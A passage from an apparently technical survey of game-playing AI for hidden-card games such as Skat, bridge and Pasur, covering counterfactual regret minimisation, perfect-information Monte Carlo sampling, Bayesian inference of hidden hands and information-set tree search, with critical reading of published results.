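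Many methods of this kind start from a public belief state, which combines what everyone has seen with the probability of each possible hand for each player. Suppose Ann has led the 3, and x is the probability that her other card is the 2. Taking the trick earns Bob 1 point and ducking earns 3x on average, so the position is worth the larger of 1 and 3x to him. The value of a public belief state depends on the whole distribution of hands, whereas a face-up solver can give a position a single number.

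A program that solves such a position again can be exploited if it just picks the best reply to its current beliefs. In the equilibrium, taking and ducking a low lead earn Bob the same, so a program that solves the positions after the 3 and the 2 separately might duck one and take the other, which Ann could exploit. Safe re-solving prevents this by requiring that the opponent do no better with any possible hand against the new strategy than against the old one. Suppose the program originally planned to take every low lead, so that Ann makes 3 points with either hand after leading the 3. Ducking would give her 4 points when she holds the 5 and 3, so the program may not switch to ducking.

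These methods need a probability and a value for every possible private hand at every position they examine, so the computation grows with the amount of hidden information. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) say in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that this limits the methods to games with little hidden information, such as hold'em, which has 1,326 possible private hands. At the start of a Skat deal, a player has nearly 50,000 times as many possible hands. In bridge, even after dummy appears, each hidden hand has 8.1 billion possibilities, about six million times as many as in hold'em.

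The lists of possible hands shrink as players reveal their cards. By the seventh trick in Skat, 14 cards are still hidden and each player holds four of them, so there are only 1,001 possible hands. Bridge falls below hold'em's figure at the tenth trick, when there are 495 possible hands. Endings of this size are manageable, and researchers have run CFR on Skat endgames. But the program also needs the probability of each hand at the start of the ending, which depends on how the players would have played the earlier tricks.

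### Pasur on a graphics processor

*Solving Pasur Using GPU-Accelerated Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Baghal, 2025) reports near-equilibrium strategies for a much longer game. Pasur is a fishing game, in which players use cards from their hands to capture face-up cards on the table. A number card captures cards that bring the total to 11. Two players go through a 52-card pack in six rounds, each playing four cards per round. Baghal ran CFR on 500 random deals, whose game trees averaged over a billion nodes, using a computer with 32 GB of memory and a graphics processor with 10 GB.

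The program saves memory by working backwards, so the graphics processor has to hold only one round at a time. It solves the last round, passes the resulting values to the end of the fifth round, solves the fifth round, and continues back to the start.

This works because the players in these trees can see each other's hands and each tree follows one fixed order of the pack. An ordinary minimax search could in principle find the exact value of such a tree without mixed strategies. With hidden hands, solving the rounds separately would run into non-locality, because the likely hands at the start of a round depend on how the players acted in earlier ones. Baghal leaves hidden hands to future work. The paper does not measure exploitability, and judges convergence by how close the strategies from earlier passes are to the final one. The result is a large open-card computation, so it does not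 show that CFR can solve a hidden-hand game of this length.

### Partnerships

Bridge and Skat have a further obstacle, because CFR's guarantee requires perfect recall and a partnership treated as one player lacks it. One remedy is to imagine a coordinator who knows only what both partners know. Because the coordinator cannot see the partners' hands, they give the partner whose turn it is a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to every hand that partner might hold. The coordinator has perfect recall, so CFR's guarantee holds again, but the number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the number of possible hands. With twelve possible hands and two actions for each, there are 2¹², or 4,096.

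In *Team Belief DAG*, Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2023) introduced a compact graph of the coordinator's choices that merges branches leading to the same set of possibilities. They tested it on versions of poker and liar's dice. The following results are for three-player Kuhn poker, where each player gets one card and two players form a team. The times are for reaching an exploitability of one ten-thousandth of the payoff range.

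| Cards in the pack | Ways the game can end | Links in the team's graph | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 312 | 6,711 | under 0.01 seconds |
| 6 | 1,560 | 336,944 | 0.12 seconds |
| 8 | 4,368 | 15,564,765 | 32 seconds |
| 12 | 17,160 | more than 60 gigabytes could hold | not solved |

An older integer programming method solved the twelve-card version in 1.4 seconds, but it has only weak guarantees about its running time. It took over three hours on one version of liar's dice that the new method solved in a minute and a half.

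The graph grows with the number of combinations of private cards that the partners might hold. There are 132 combinations with a twelve-card pack, but 8.4 × 10¹⁶ for two bridge defenders once dummy is on the table.

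## Measurements of how much face-up sampling loses, 2010 to 2025

Nobody can compute an equilibrium of full-sized bridge or Skat, so nobody can measure directly how far PIMC falls short of one. Programs that used PIMC were playing both games about as well as human experts, even though Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote in their AI textbook that the method can produce a course of action that "no sane person would follow". In 2010, Long and colleagues tried to explain this success by comparing PIMC with equilibrium play in artificial games small enough to solve, then checking which of those games Skat and Hearts resemble.

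They pointed out that a wrong value does not always lead to a wrong move. In the queen-of-spades example, PIMC overrates line C, which postpones the guess. The error matters only because line D is better. Without D, C would be as good as A or B, so overrating it would do no harm.

### Three properties of a game tree

Long and colleagues described each game by three numbers between 0 and 1:

- Leaf correlation is the probability that the last choice in the game makes no difference, because every option leads to the same result.
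- Bias is the probability that, when the last choice makes no difference, the result is a win for one particular player. A value of 0.5 favours neither side.
- The disambiguation factor measures how quickly a player's information sets shrink during play. At 0, players learn nothing about the hidden information before the end. At 1, they know everything from their first turn.

In the artificial games, two players alternate for a total of eight moves, each with two options. Each player starts with eight possible worlds, which makes 64 deals and 16,384 complete histories. The winner scores 1 and the loser −1. Whenever a player is about to move, each of their information sets splits in half with a probability equal to the disambiguation factor. Each half then splits again with the same probability, and so on. At a factor of 0.6, a player knows the actual world by their fourth and last turn about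 82% of the time.

For each combination of settings, the researchers generated 10,000 trees and used CFR to find an equilibrium of each. PIMC then played against the equilibrium strategy twice on every tree, once from each side. A random player did the same for comparison.

In the settings that Long plots, PIMC lost at most about 0.2 points per game, equivalent to winning 40% of games instead of 50%, while the random player lost up to 0.9. PIMC did worst when leaf correlation was low, meaning that the last choice usually decides the result. A player who can see everything can then win from almost anywhere by choosing correctly at the end, so PIMC finds little difference between its earlier options. Those options matter when information is hidden, because the player may not know which final choice is right. A strong bias helped PIMC slightly, since it makes large parts of the tree a win for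 the same side.

PIMC lost most when the disambiguation factor was in the middle of its range. Near 1, the players soon have full information, so face-up values are correct. Near 0, luck matters so much that even an equilibrium player gains little, and random play does fairly well too. PIMC's advantage over random play grew as the factor rose. Between 0.7 and 0.9, a low leaf correlation even helped, because a win was often still available once the true world became known.

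### Skat, Hearts and Kuhn poker

To measure these properties in real games, the researchers used 10,000 deals of each type of Skat contract, with bidding by humans, and 3,000 deals of Hearts. They played cards at random until every remaining choice would end the game, then checked whether those choices led to different results. They also recorded how much the number of possible worlds fell between a player's consecutive turns.

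| | Leaf correlation | Bias | Disambiguation factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skat and Hearts | 0.8 to nearly 1 | varies from deal to deal | about 0.6 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In artificial game trees with values like those of Skat, PIMC lost about 0.1 points per game to equilibrium play, give or take 0.05 depending on the bias of the deal. This is equivalent to winning about 45% of games instead of 50%. PIMC scored about 0.4 points more than random play.

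Applying this figure to Skat is a large extrapolation. A player in the artificial trees starts with eight possible worlds and usually ends up with one. A Skat player starts with nearly 43 million and, if nobody has looked at the skat or failed to follow suit, still has 90 at the ninth trick. A Skat deal also takes 30 card plays, while a game in the trees takes eight moves. The trees are therefore more reliable evidence of which kinds of game PIMC handles well than of how much it loses in any particular game.

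Kuhn poker has very different values, and it is small enough for an exact test. The table gives average winnings in bets per hand.

| | Against equilibrium play | Against the best reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PIMC as first player | −0.056 | −0.083 |
| PIMC as second player | 0.056 | −0.166 |
| Random play as first player | −0.161 | −0.417 |
| Random play as second player | −0.130 | −0.500 |

Against the equilibrium strategy, PIMC gets the full equilibrium value in both seats, which for the first player is a loss of 1/18 of a bet per hand, or about 0.056. PIMC never chooses a dominated action, and its other mistakes lose nothing against that strategy. An opponent who knows how PIMC plays can exploit those mistakes, and PIMC then does 0.22 bets per hand worse as second player.

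The five-card game shows the same pattern. If Ann always leads the 3 from 3 and 2, as a face-up search does, she loses nothing against Bob's equilibrium strategy but a third of a point per deal against his best reply. A program that loses little to an equilibrium opponent may therefore still be easy to exploit, and Long and colleagues did not determine how much PIMC would lose to an opponent who targeted its mistakes.

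Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, found that Legends of Code and Magic, a two-player game in which each player draws cards from a hidden deck, has high correlation, little bias and rapid disambiguation, which should suit PIMC. Rubin's program samples worlds, as PIMC does, but uses a neural network to judge positions after the opponent's next turn instead of solving them to the end. It won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL, a champion program that does not search. Without the search, it won 26.8%.

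Rubin then trained new opponents specifically to beat each program. They won 90% of their games against ByteRL, 62% against the searching program when it sampled 16 worlds, and 69% when it sampled 64. Sampling made the program harder to exploit than a fixed policy, but a stronger attacker might have won more. The result is also weak evidence of how much sampling loses in bridge or Skat, where the cards interact differently and programs usually solve the sampled deals exactly.

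### The last three tricks of Skat

Skat endings are small enough for a direct comparison. With three tricks left, the players hold nine cards between them and the skat contains two, and these can be distributed in at most 92,400 ways. In about 85% of deals, one side has already won by this point because it has enough card points.

Long and colleagues took 3,000 of the undecided deals from games between humans. They used CFR to compute a strategy for each ending and compared it with PIMC. Both methods treated every distribution of the 11 cards as equally likely, except those ruled out by a player's earlier failure to follow suit.

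PIMC lost an average of 0.42 tournament points per undecided deal. If its mistakes lose no points in the other 85% of deals, the average loss over all deals is 0.063 points. A typical tournament has 180 deals per player, so the expected loss is 11.3 points, and the standard deviation from luck is 778 points. A player would need about 3.4 million deals to detect the difference at two standard errors. PIMC's mistakes in the last three tricks therefore have almost no effect on who wins a tournament.

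One weakness of the test is that CFR may not have found an equilibrium with three players. The opponents also did not try to exploit PIMC, so the loss could be larger for the same reason as in Kuhn poker. The test also did not cover the first seven tricks, when players know least about each other's cards. Long extends the loss of 0.42 points to every full deal, which he calls "a big assumption". The total would then be 15 points over the 36 deals of a standard list. Even that loss would be modest compared with the 937 points per list that Kermit, the PIMC program Long helped to build, averaged online.

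Another of Long's experiments suggests that mistakes lose more points in earlier tricks. Ordinary PIMC assumes that the next player will make the best face-up play. A recursive version runs PIMC from that player's seat to predict which card they would choose. Over 1,000 partly played deals, the recursive version scored 1.2 more points per deal than Kermit when the programs took over at the sixth trick, and less than 0.5 more when they took over at the eighth. It needed about 100 times as much computation. Results of single Skat deals have a standard deviation of about 58 points, so 1,000 deals is a small sample. However, each program played both sides of every deal, which removes much of the luck.

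Evidence also suggests that face-up values are a reasonable guide to good human play. Long applied Ginsberg's count of face-up errors to Skat, counting plays that turned a winning position into a losing one. Among 65 people who had each played at least 2,000 games online, error rates ranged from about 12% to 22% of the occasions when such an error was possible, and players with higher scores tended to make fewer errors. The error rate also fell as the deal went on.

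### Face-up predictions and actual results

In 2025, Edelkamp compared face-up predictions with results on a much larger scale. Three copies of a Skat program played 10 million random deals, using statistics from earlier games to choose their bids and discards. Nobody bid on about 3% of the deals. For the rest, a face-up solver predicted whether the declarer would win.

In a suit game, one suit and the four jacks are trumps, while in grand only the jacks are. In null, the declarer must lose every trick and can raise the game's value by laying their hand face up. The percentages below come from Edelkamp's counts.

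| Contract | Games | Predicted losses | Predicted losses that the declarer won | Predicted wins that the declarer lost | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suit | 6,243,364 | 33% | 47% | 4% | 82% |
| Grand | 2,586,769 | 10% | 68% | 2% | 92% |
| Null, hand hidden | 466,051 | 69% | 51% | 2% | 64% |
| Null, hand exposed | 404,681 | 10% | 2% | 1% | 99% |

In 87% of the games where the solver's prediction differed from the result, the declarer won after the solver had predicted a loss. The solver calculates results as if every player could see all the cards, which helps the defenders more than the declarer. A declarer who has picked up the skat knows where 12 of the 32 cards are, while each defender knows only their own ten and not their partner's.

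In an example from Long without trumps, a declarer holds the ace of diamonds and the tens of clubs and spades, discards one of the tens, and must win both remaining tricks. One defender holds the aces of clubs and spades. When the declarer leads the ace of diamonds, this defender must discard one of those aces without knowing which ten the declarer kept. The declarer wins half the time. With the cards face up, the defender always keeps the right ace, so a solver predicts a loss.

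The agreement rate depends heavily on how often the solver predicts a loss, because its predicted wins are nearly always right. Agreement is higher in grand than in suit games because the solver predicted far fewer losses in grand, even though declarers won a larger share of the games it predicted they would lose. If it had predicted a loss in 69% of grand games, as it did in hidden null games, and its predicted wins and losses had each been right as often as before, agreement in grand would have been only about 53%.

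Defenders in null games play better when the declarer's hand is exposed than when it is hidden. Suppose the declarer's only weak card is a lone 9 of hearts, and the defenders hold the 7 and 8 of hearts, one each. If one defender leads the 7 and the other plays the 8, the declarer has to win the trick and loses the game. Defenders who cannot see the 9 may instead lead a suit the declarer does not have, which lets the declarer discard the 9. When the declarer's hand is exposed, each defender can see 20 of the 32 cards, leaving only 66 ways to divide the other 12 between their partner and the skat. The defenders can then usually find the winning defence, so declarers won only 2% of the exposed games they were predicted to lose.

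Declarers also choose between these contracts according to their cards. They can expose a safe null hand for a higher score, but they have a reason to hide a hand with a weakness that the defenders might not find. This helps explain why the solver predicted losses in 69% of hidden null games but only 10% of exposed ones.

Edelkamp treats agreement with the solver as a measure of how well the program plays, but it is a doubtful one. Someone who always predicted a win for the declarer would have been right in 95% of grand games and 66% of hidden null games, more often than the solver. In a further test on about 82,000 deals that humans had already played, the program won 85% as declarer and the humans had won 84%. The program's results agreed with the solver 85% of the time and the humans' only 77%. The program had lost fewer of the predicted wins, but it had also won fewer of the predicted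 losses. (The program chose its own contracts, so it did not always play the same game as the human.)

PIMC's solver is also least useful when it predicts a loss. In Long's example, every card loses when the hands are face up, so a program that compares only wins and losses might lead the ten and give up an even chance of success. Kermit avoids this by choosing the line that earns more card points when all lines seem to lose, but that rule can also lead to worse play.

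In another of Long's deals, again without trumps, the declarer holds the ace of clubs and the 8 and 7 of spades and must discard one card. The declarer can win both remaining tricks by keeping the ace, but only if the defender on lead chooses the ten of clubs instead of the ten of hearts. A face-up solver assumes the defender will choose correctly, so it finds that every discard loses, and the rule then favours discarding the ace to save its 11 points. PIMC keeps the ace when it averages over all possible worlds, because in some of them the ace wins a trick even against perfect defence. But if the program has correctly worked out where every card is, it considers only the actual world, discards the ace and is certain to lose.

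## Inferring the hidden hands from bids and plays, 2009 to 2026

PIMC usually plays better when it samples the likelier deals more often. Since 2009, several Skat programs have estimated how likely each deal is from the other players' bids and the cards they have played.

Uniform sampling treats every world that fits the rules as equally likely. That is correct just after the deal, but players then bid and play according to the cards they hold. If P(w) is the probability of world w before another player takes action a, Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

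P(w | a) = P(a | w) P(w) / Σ_w′ P(a | w′) P(w′).

After several actions, a world's weight is the product of the probabilities of those actions in that world. The program can leave out its own actions because it cannot distinguish the worlds and would have acted the same way in each.

### The missing jack of clubs

Suppose a Skat declarer has picked up the skat, has chosen spades as trumps and holds the jack of spades. One defender holds the highest trump, the jack of clubs. The 20 unseen cards can be split between the two defenders in 184,756 ways, and each defender has the jack of clubs in half of them.

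The declarer leads the ace of hearts with four hearts unseen. The left-hand defender discards a club and so has no hearts. The right-hand defender plays a low heart and must have the other three. Of the 15 other unseen cards, the left-hand defender holds nine and the right-hand defender six. Only 5,005 worlds remain, and the left-hand defender has the jack in 60% of them.

A high bid in Skat can suggest that a player lacks the top jacks. Each bid is the value of a possible game, calculated by multiplying a base value for the suit (12 for clubs) by a multiplier. The multiplier is usually one more than the number of top jacks in a row that the player holds, or lacks. A player with the jack of clubs but not the jack of spades has a multiplier of 2, so a clubs game is worth 24. A player with neither has a multiplier of at least 3 and could bid clubs up to 36.

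The right-hand defender bid up to 24 and then passed. Suppose that players without the jack of spades stop at 24 three times as often when they have the jack of clubs as when they lack it. The odds that the jack is on the right were 2 to 3, and multiplying by three makes them 2 to 1. Its probability of being there has risen from 40% to 67%. (The bid is also evidence about the defender's suits, which this calculation ignores.)

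### Kermit

GIB estimated P(a | w) by checking what it would have done in each sampled world. *Improving State Evaluation, Inference, and Search in Trick-Based Card Games* (Buro, Long and colleagues, 2009) gives two reasons for not doing this in the Skat program Kermit. First, Kermit's bidding system could judge only 160 positions per second, while a declarer may have to consider hundreds of thousands of hands. Second, a program that always makes the same choice with the same cards gives every action a probability of 0 or 1, so it rules out the true world if a human bids differently than it would have.

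Kermit instead learned from 22 million games that people of varying skill had played online. Its hand evaluation estimates a declarer's chance of winning from the ten cards held, the two discarded, the contract and the seat. For null games, it looks up how safe the cards in each suit are and multiplies the four results. Edelkamp traces this approximation to the chess champion Emanuel Lasker, who also wrote about Skat. For trump games, it estimates the tricks and card points the trumps and side suits will win, then converts these into a probability. Because the estimates come from real games, they reflect the defenders' ignorance of the other hands, which open-card solving leaves out.

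To decide whether to bid, Kermit considers all 231 pairs of cards that might be in the skat. For each pair, it finds the best choice of contract and discard, and it bids if its average chance of winning is at least 60%.

During the play, Kermit weights each world by how well the other players' original hands fit their bids. For features such as suit lengths and high cards, it compares how often each feature occurs with a given bid to how often it would occur by chance. (The published formula multiplies these two frequencies, but it should divide the first by the second, since a common feature appears in more worlds.) A defender can also use the declarer's contract, which is more informative than the bid.

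Buro and colleagues tested the full program against versions with less inference. The scores are tournament points per 36 deals, with a standard error of about 50.

| Opponent | Full inference | Opponent's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No inference | 996 | 779 |
| Inference only as declarer | 986 | 801 |
| Inference only as defender | 861 | 820 |

Nearly all the gain came from defending. A defender starts with far more possible worlds than the declarer and can learn more from the bidding.

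Inference did not measurably help Kermit against XSkat, a simple program that follows fixed rules. Kermit beat it by 559 points with inference and 551 without. Buro and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that the method is robust against unfamiliar opponents.

Kermit also played Ron Link and Eric Luz, members of the Canadian team that won the world championships in 2006 and 2008. It averaged 876 points to Link's 898 over 408 deals, and 836 to Luz's 739 over about 2,300. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the results are consistent with Kermit playing at expert level but do not show which player was strongest.

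### Predicting where each card is

Kermit inferred the hidden cards only from the bidding and the contract. Solinas and colleagues trained neural networks on 20 million human games to use the card play as well. Each network receives the bids, the contract and every card played so far. For each of the 32 cards, it estimates the probability that the card started in each of the three hands and in the skat. The weight of a world is the product of the probabilities of its 32 card locations.

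The network runs only once per decision. Multiplying the probabilities for all 42 million worlds a defender may face takes about two seconds, but most decisions are much quicker. In matches that sampled 320 worlds per decision, the program averaged 0.29 seconds per card, compared with 0.09 for Kermit's inference.

With that sample size, the new method beat Kermit's inference by 4.7 points per deal in suit games and 4.8 in null. Its 2.1-point lead in grand games was not statistically significant. People tend to declare grand only with very strong hands, so declarers in the test won about 92% of these games whichever method the programs used.

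Given only the bids and the contract, the network did slightly worse than Kermit's method, so the gain came from the card play.

Multiplying separate probabilities ignores connections between cards. A player who stops bidding at 24 probably has exactly one of the two black jacks. If the network gives each jack a 50% chance of being in that hand, multiplying gives a 25% chance that the player has both and a 25% chance that the player has neither, though each of these outcomes should be much less likely.

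### Asking what a human would have done

Rebstock and colleagues returned to Bayes' rule and avoided this problem. They trained networks to imitate human choices at each stage of the game. For a sampled world, their program estimates how likely each player would have been to make each of their actual bids, discards and plays with the cards that world gives them, then multiplies these probabilities.

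The program sometimes has to account for choices it did not observe. If everyone else passes at 24, the auction winner's maximum bid might have been 24 or 48, so the program adds the probabilities of all the maximum bids that would have produced the same auction.

A defender also doesn't know which cards the declarer held before picking up the skat. *Improving AI in Skat through Human Imitation and Policy Based Inference* (Rebstock, 2019) puts the largest information set at about 2.8 billion states, which is the 42.7 million worlds a defender may face times the 66 pairs of cards the declarer might have picked up. The program evaluates a sample of 20,000 worlds and usually ignores earlier decisions that depend on which pair the declarer picked up.

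In matches of 5,000 pairs of games, each kind of inference beat uniform sampling. The table gives the gain in tournament points per deal.

| Inference | Suit | Grand | Null |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kermit's | 4.65 | 1.35 | 3.84 |
| Card locations | 7.98 | 3.89 | 6.45 |
| Human choices | 10.43 | 3.55 | 6.33 |

When the last two played each other, the method based on human choices won by 2.32 points in suit games and 1.57 in null. Its lead of 0.64 in grand was not significant. That method took about five times as long to choose a card.

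Rebstock and colleagues then gave one copy of the program the actual deal, so that its inference was perfect. This copy beat the card-location program by 9.82 points per deal in null, but lost by 3.25 in suit games and 8.49 in grand. The researchers left the reason open, but a likely one is the problem in Long's discard example, where a declarer who knew the whole deal gave up the chance that a defender would make a mistake. In null, the program probably gains more from seeing the declarer's weak suit when defending than it loses from this problem.

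More accurate probabilities do not always improve PIMC, because they can correct some errors from non-locality but do not change how PIMC evaluates each world.

### Finding worlds that fit

All these methods need a set of worlds to weigh. A program can list every world in Skat but not in Hearts. The simplest alternative is to deal the unseen cards at random and reject any deal that breaks a known restriction. In the jack example, after the first trick, about one random deal in ten gives the left-hand defender no hearts. With more restrictions, the program may reject nearly every deal.

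*History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games* (Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues, 2023) shows that constructing even one history that fits the public record can be intractable. The proof uses a game in which one player secretly sets a list of variables to true or false. The game then reveals a series of conditions that these settings satisfy, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Reconstructing a possible history means finding settings that satisfy all the conditions. This is 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

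They also proved that a program can list all the possible histories efficiently only if their number grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the public record. Poker with two private cards per player meets this condition. If the number of private cards also grows, the number of histories can grow exponentially. Even a fixed number of histories can be too many to list in practice, as in Hearts.

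Constructing a single history is much easier in trick-taking games, because the restrictions concern who can hold which suit. Suppose two players have three hidden cards each, and the unseen cards are three spades, one heart and two clubs. If the first player has no clubs and the second has no hearts, the first must hold the heart and two spades, and the second must hold both clubs and one spade. Only three of the 20 ways to divide the six cards meet these conditions.

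For larger problems, the program builds a network in which cards flow from suits to players. Each suit supplies its unseen cards, each player accepts as many as they still hold, and no suit is linked to a player who is out of it. A standard maximum-flow algorithm finds a possible number of cards of each suit for each player. The program then chooses the exact cards and adds the public bids and plays to get a complete history.

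One possible history is not yet a fair sample. To get one, Solinas and colleagues use a Gibbs sampler, a method that makes small random changes to a history:

1. Give one player a card of one suit in exchange for a card of another, then move cards between the other players until every hand has the right size and obeys the known restrictions. Find all the deals that such exchanges can produce.
2. Choose one of these neighbouring deals at random.
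3. Accept the new history h′ in place of the current history h with probability min{1, P(h′)n / (P(h)n′)}, where n and n′ are the numbers of neighbours of the old and new deals.

If both deals have the same number of neighbours and the new history is half as likely, the program accepts it half the time. It compares only two histories at a time, so it does not need to list the rest or add up their probabilities. Over a long run, it visits each history in proportion to its probability under the assumed strategies.

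The researchers tested the sampler on Oh Hell, a trick-taking game, with small packs and three players. They used it to estimate the average result from a given position when all players followed fixed strategies. In the largest test, 544,320 histories fitted the public record. The sampler made a good estimate from 400 histories, with 20 small changes before each, or 8,000 in all. It did better than drawing histories uniformly and correcting their weights, and nearly as well as sampling from the exact probabilities.

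In Oh Hell with a full 52-card pack, more than 10⁶¹ histories can fit the public record. The researchers did not prove how many changes the sampler would need for a game of that size, or test whether the sampler would improve a program's play.

### Edelkamp's tables and rules

Edelkamp's Skat program relies more on explicit knowledge. *Representing and Reducing Uncertainty for Enumerating the Belief Space* (2020) describes a version that used expert rules for the first few tricks, which helped it rule out worlds. For example, its defenders by convention played their lowest-valued card when the declarer led and their highest otherwise, so each could tell which cards the other did not have. The program also ignored discards that would have lowered the declarer's chance of winning by more than 20% compared with the best choice. From about the fifth or sixth trick, it solved up to 1,000 remaining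 worlds with all cards visible and chose its card by a vote over the results.

The outer-learning system that Edelkamp described in 2025 improves decisions before and at the start of play. It began with tables of results from more than 200 million human games. For suit games, it groups hands by nine features, including the number of trumps, the jacks and the bids, and estimates the chance of winning from the share of games the declarer won in each group. It uses a similar table to compare opening leads, such as an ace and a lower card from the same suit.

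The program then played itself, added the results to the tables and used the new tables in later games. After 30 million games, its agreement with the open-card solver on 83,844 human deals had risen from 84.5% to 84.78%. When the program started without the human tables, agreement reached only 83.76% after 22 million games, because many groups had too little data. For grand, the table shrank from 113,066 entries to 18,789.

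Agreement with the solver is a doubtful measure of skill, so direct matches are more useful. Over 9,080 deals between two copies of the new program and one of the old, the new copies averaged 6,813 points more than the old one, but they finished 11,040 points apart from each other. Over 8,127 deals between one new copy and two old ones, the new copy beat the old copies' average by 11,683 points, while the old copies finished 7,596 points apart. Edelkamp calls this clear dominance, but luck could account for much of the lead, since identical copies also finished thousands of points apart.

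Edelkamp (2026), in *Inner-Learning*, turned to what the program infers during play. A typical rule excludes a set of cards from one player's hand. For instance, if a player fails to follow a suit, one rule excludes that suit from the player's hand. Edelkamp extracted 122 rules from the program's existing code and added 11 from an expert's strategy notes. Six more limit the number of cards a player can hold from a group, such as the jacks.

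| Version | Games won by the declarer | Points per 36 deals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original program | 84.65% | 946.3 |
| 122 extracted rules | 85.09% | 952.9 |
| With 11 expert rules | 85.13% | 953.6 |
| With 6 limits on groups (139 rules) | 85.84% | 962.6 |

The extracted rules were meant to reproduce the original program, so the first improvement probably comes from Edelkamp fixing bugs during the extraction. The expert rules made no measurable difference. The six limits on groups brought the largest gain, and the whole system added less than 1% to the running time.

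The published description of these percentages misleadingly defines a win as success in all three seats, but the counts match the share of 82,442 games that the declarer won. In the same counts, agreement with the solver fell from 84.78% to 84.05% as the declarer's results improved. About 80% of the extra wins came from deals the solver had predicted the declarer would lose.

A higher win rate for the declarer in self-play does not prove that the program became stronger, because the defenders changed too and may have become worse. Kermit's inference had mainly helped defenders, which would make declarers win less often. A match between the old and new programs, with each taking every seat in turn, would show how much each role had changed.

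### A match against a top player

In 2020, a professional Skat player working with Edelkamp judged that human experts were still consistently better than programs. In the outer-learning paper, Edelkamp says that a program has since beaten a top human player in a match of ten series of 36 deals, citing his own 2022 work. He considers 360 deals statistically relevant, but accepts that results vary so much that top humans may still have an edge.

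Scores have a standard deviation of about 58 points per deal, so over 360 deals, luck alone gives each player's average a standard error of about 110 points per series. The difference between two players has a standard error of about 155, so one would need to lead by roughly 310 points per series to reach two standard errors. Kermit outplayed an earlier PIMC program that used uniform sampling by about that margin. Edelkamp's summary gives no scores, so the match shows that the program could compete with an expert but not that it was better.

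### Misleading the model

Inference gives opponents a reason to bid and play differently from the players the model learned from. Skat players already do this in the auction. According to Edelkamp, they often stop before reaching the value of their hand, skip bids or go a step or two too far. In the jack example, a defender without the jack of clubs could stop at 24 to mislead the declarer about who holds it.

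Solinas and colleagues suggest smoothing the probabilities to allow for mistakes and deception. Suppose a defender stops at 24 with probability 0.3 when holding the jack and 0.1 without it. If the declarer assumes that half of all defenders ignore the jack and stop at 24 with probability 0.2, the two probabilities become 0.25 and 0.15. The probability that the jack is on the right then rises from 40% to 53% instead of 67%. Smoothing makes misleading bids less effective and honest bids less informative.

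Matches against other programs show that inference gains points against opponents who are not trying to exploit it. Rebstock and colleagues propose measuring the risk of exploitation by training an opponent specifically to beat their program, but leave this to future work. Their networks at least learned from many different people, so the model does not depend on everyone playing in the same style.

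Treating an inference rule as certain risks excluding the true deal. In *Inner-Learning*, if the declarer in a grand game leads an ace from a side suit before anyone has played a jack, the program concludes that the declarer has at most one of the two black jacks. Edelkamp gives this rule a confidence of 80% in an example, but writes that the program currently treats every rule as certain. A declarer with both black jacks could lead an ace to make the defenders rule out the true deal, and the program never restores a deal it has excluded.

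## Search methods that commit to one move across all possible deals, 2012 to 2024

Better inference changes which deals PIMC samples but not how it scores them, so strategy fusion remains. Since 2012, researchers have tested several search methods that choose one card for all the deals a player cannot tell apart. Each takes more computation than PIMC and still makes some of PIMC's errors.

### One tree for all the deals

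Monte Carlo tree search, which became popular through its success in Go, evaluates a move by simulating many games. Each simulation follows a tree of positions built by earlier simulations, adds a new position, and finishes the game with random moves. The tree stores each move's average result and how often it has been tried. Later simulations favour moves with good averages or few trials.

*Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012) applies Monte Carlo tree search to hidden cards using a single tree, whose nodes represent what the searching player can see. Each simulation deals the hidden cards again and follows only the branches that are legal in that deal. The simplest approach, building a separate tree for each sampled deal, has the same flaw as PIMC.

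This corrects strategy fusion in the player's own decisions. In the queen-of-spades example, the tree has one node for the position after the declarer waits. The score there for "play West for the queen" is averaged over deals where West has it and deals where East does. Waiting therefore scores about ½, less than the 1 scored by the line that works wherever the queen is.

A card that an opponent holds in only a few of the sampled deals needs special treatment. The search picks the move with the highest value of

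x̄ + 0.7 √(ln n / m),

where x̄ is the move's average result and m is the number of times the search has tried it. Normally n counts all visits to the node. A rare card would then look neglected whenever it became available, and the search would spend too much time on it. Cowling and colleagues let n count only the visits in which the move was legal.

The method was tested on three games, none of which involves taking tricks. In *Lord of the Rings: The Confrontation*, a board game with hidden pieces, the single tree beat separate trees when both ran the same number of simulations, but its simulations took two to four times as long. With one second per move it was slightly weaker, and it needed about three seconds to become clearly stronger.

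In Dou Di Zhu, a Chinese game in which players race to get rid of their cards, the single tree won 42.3% of games and separate trees won 43.6%. Separate trees that could see every card won 56.5%. The single tree did better than separate trees in the 1,421 deals, out of 5,000, where seeing every card gave a clear advantage, and worse in most of the others. One likely reason is that the opponents had about 88 possible opening plays in any one deal but about 1,500 across a thousand sampled deals, so the search used up its simulations close to the root. Trick-taking games have far fewer branches because a player can only play one card at a time.

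The evidence from trick-taking games is mixed. The card-game app company AI Factory (2013) reported that the method played Spades better than a program built on expert knowledge. Furtak (2013) wrote in *Symmetries and Search in Trick-Taking Card Games* that related tree searches had beaten the best earlier Hearts programs but not PIMC in Skat.

### The leak

Furtak, who worked with Michael Buro on the Skat program Kermit, objected that this kind of search reveals the player's own cards to the simulated opponents. Every sampled deal has to agree with what the player knows, so the player holds the same hand in every simulation. The simulated opponents adapt their moves to the results and gradually come to play against that hand as if they knew it.

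Long's Skat ending shows the effect of this. A defender must throw away the ace of clubs or the ace of spades without knowing which ten the declarer kept. If the declarer kept the ten of spades, the declarer holds that card in every simulation. The tree soon records that throwing the ace of spades loses for the defender, so the simulated defender stops doing it. The search then predicts a certain loss for the declarer, as a face-up solver does, although the declarer's real chance of winning is one half.

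If the program also sampled deals in which the player holds other cards, most simulations would be about hands the player does not have. Furtak considered this approach hopeless except in small endings. Bouzy and colleagues make the same objection to the version of the method that keeps a separate tree for each player. They also doubt the averages at the opponents' nodes in the single-tree version, because those nodes represent what the searching player knows rather than what the opponent knows.

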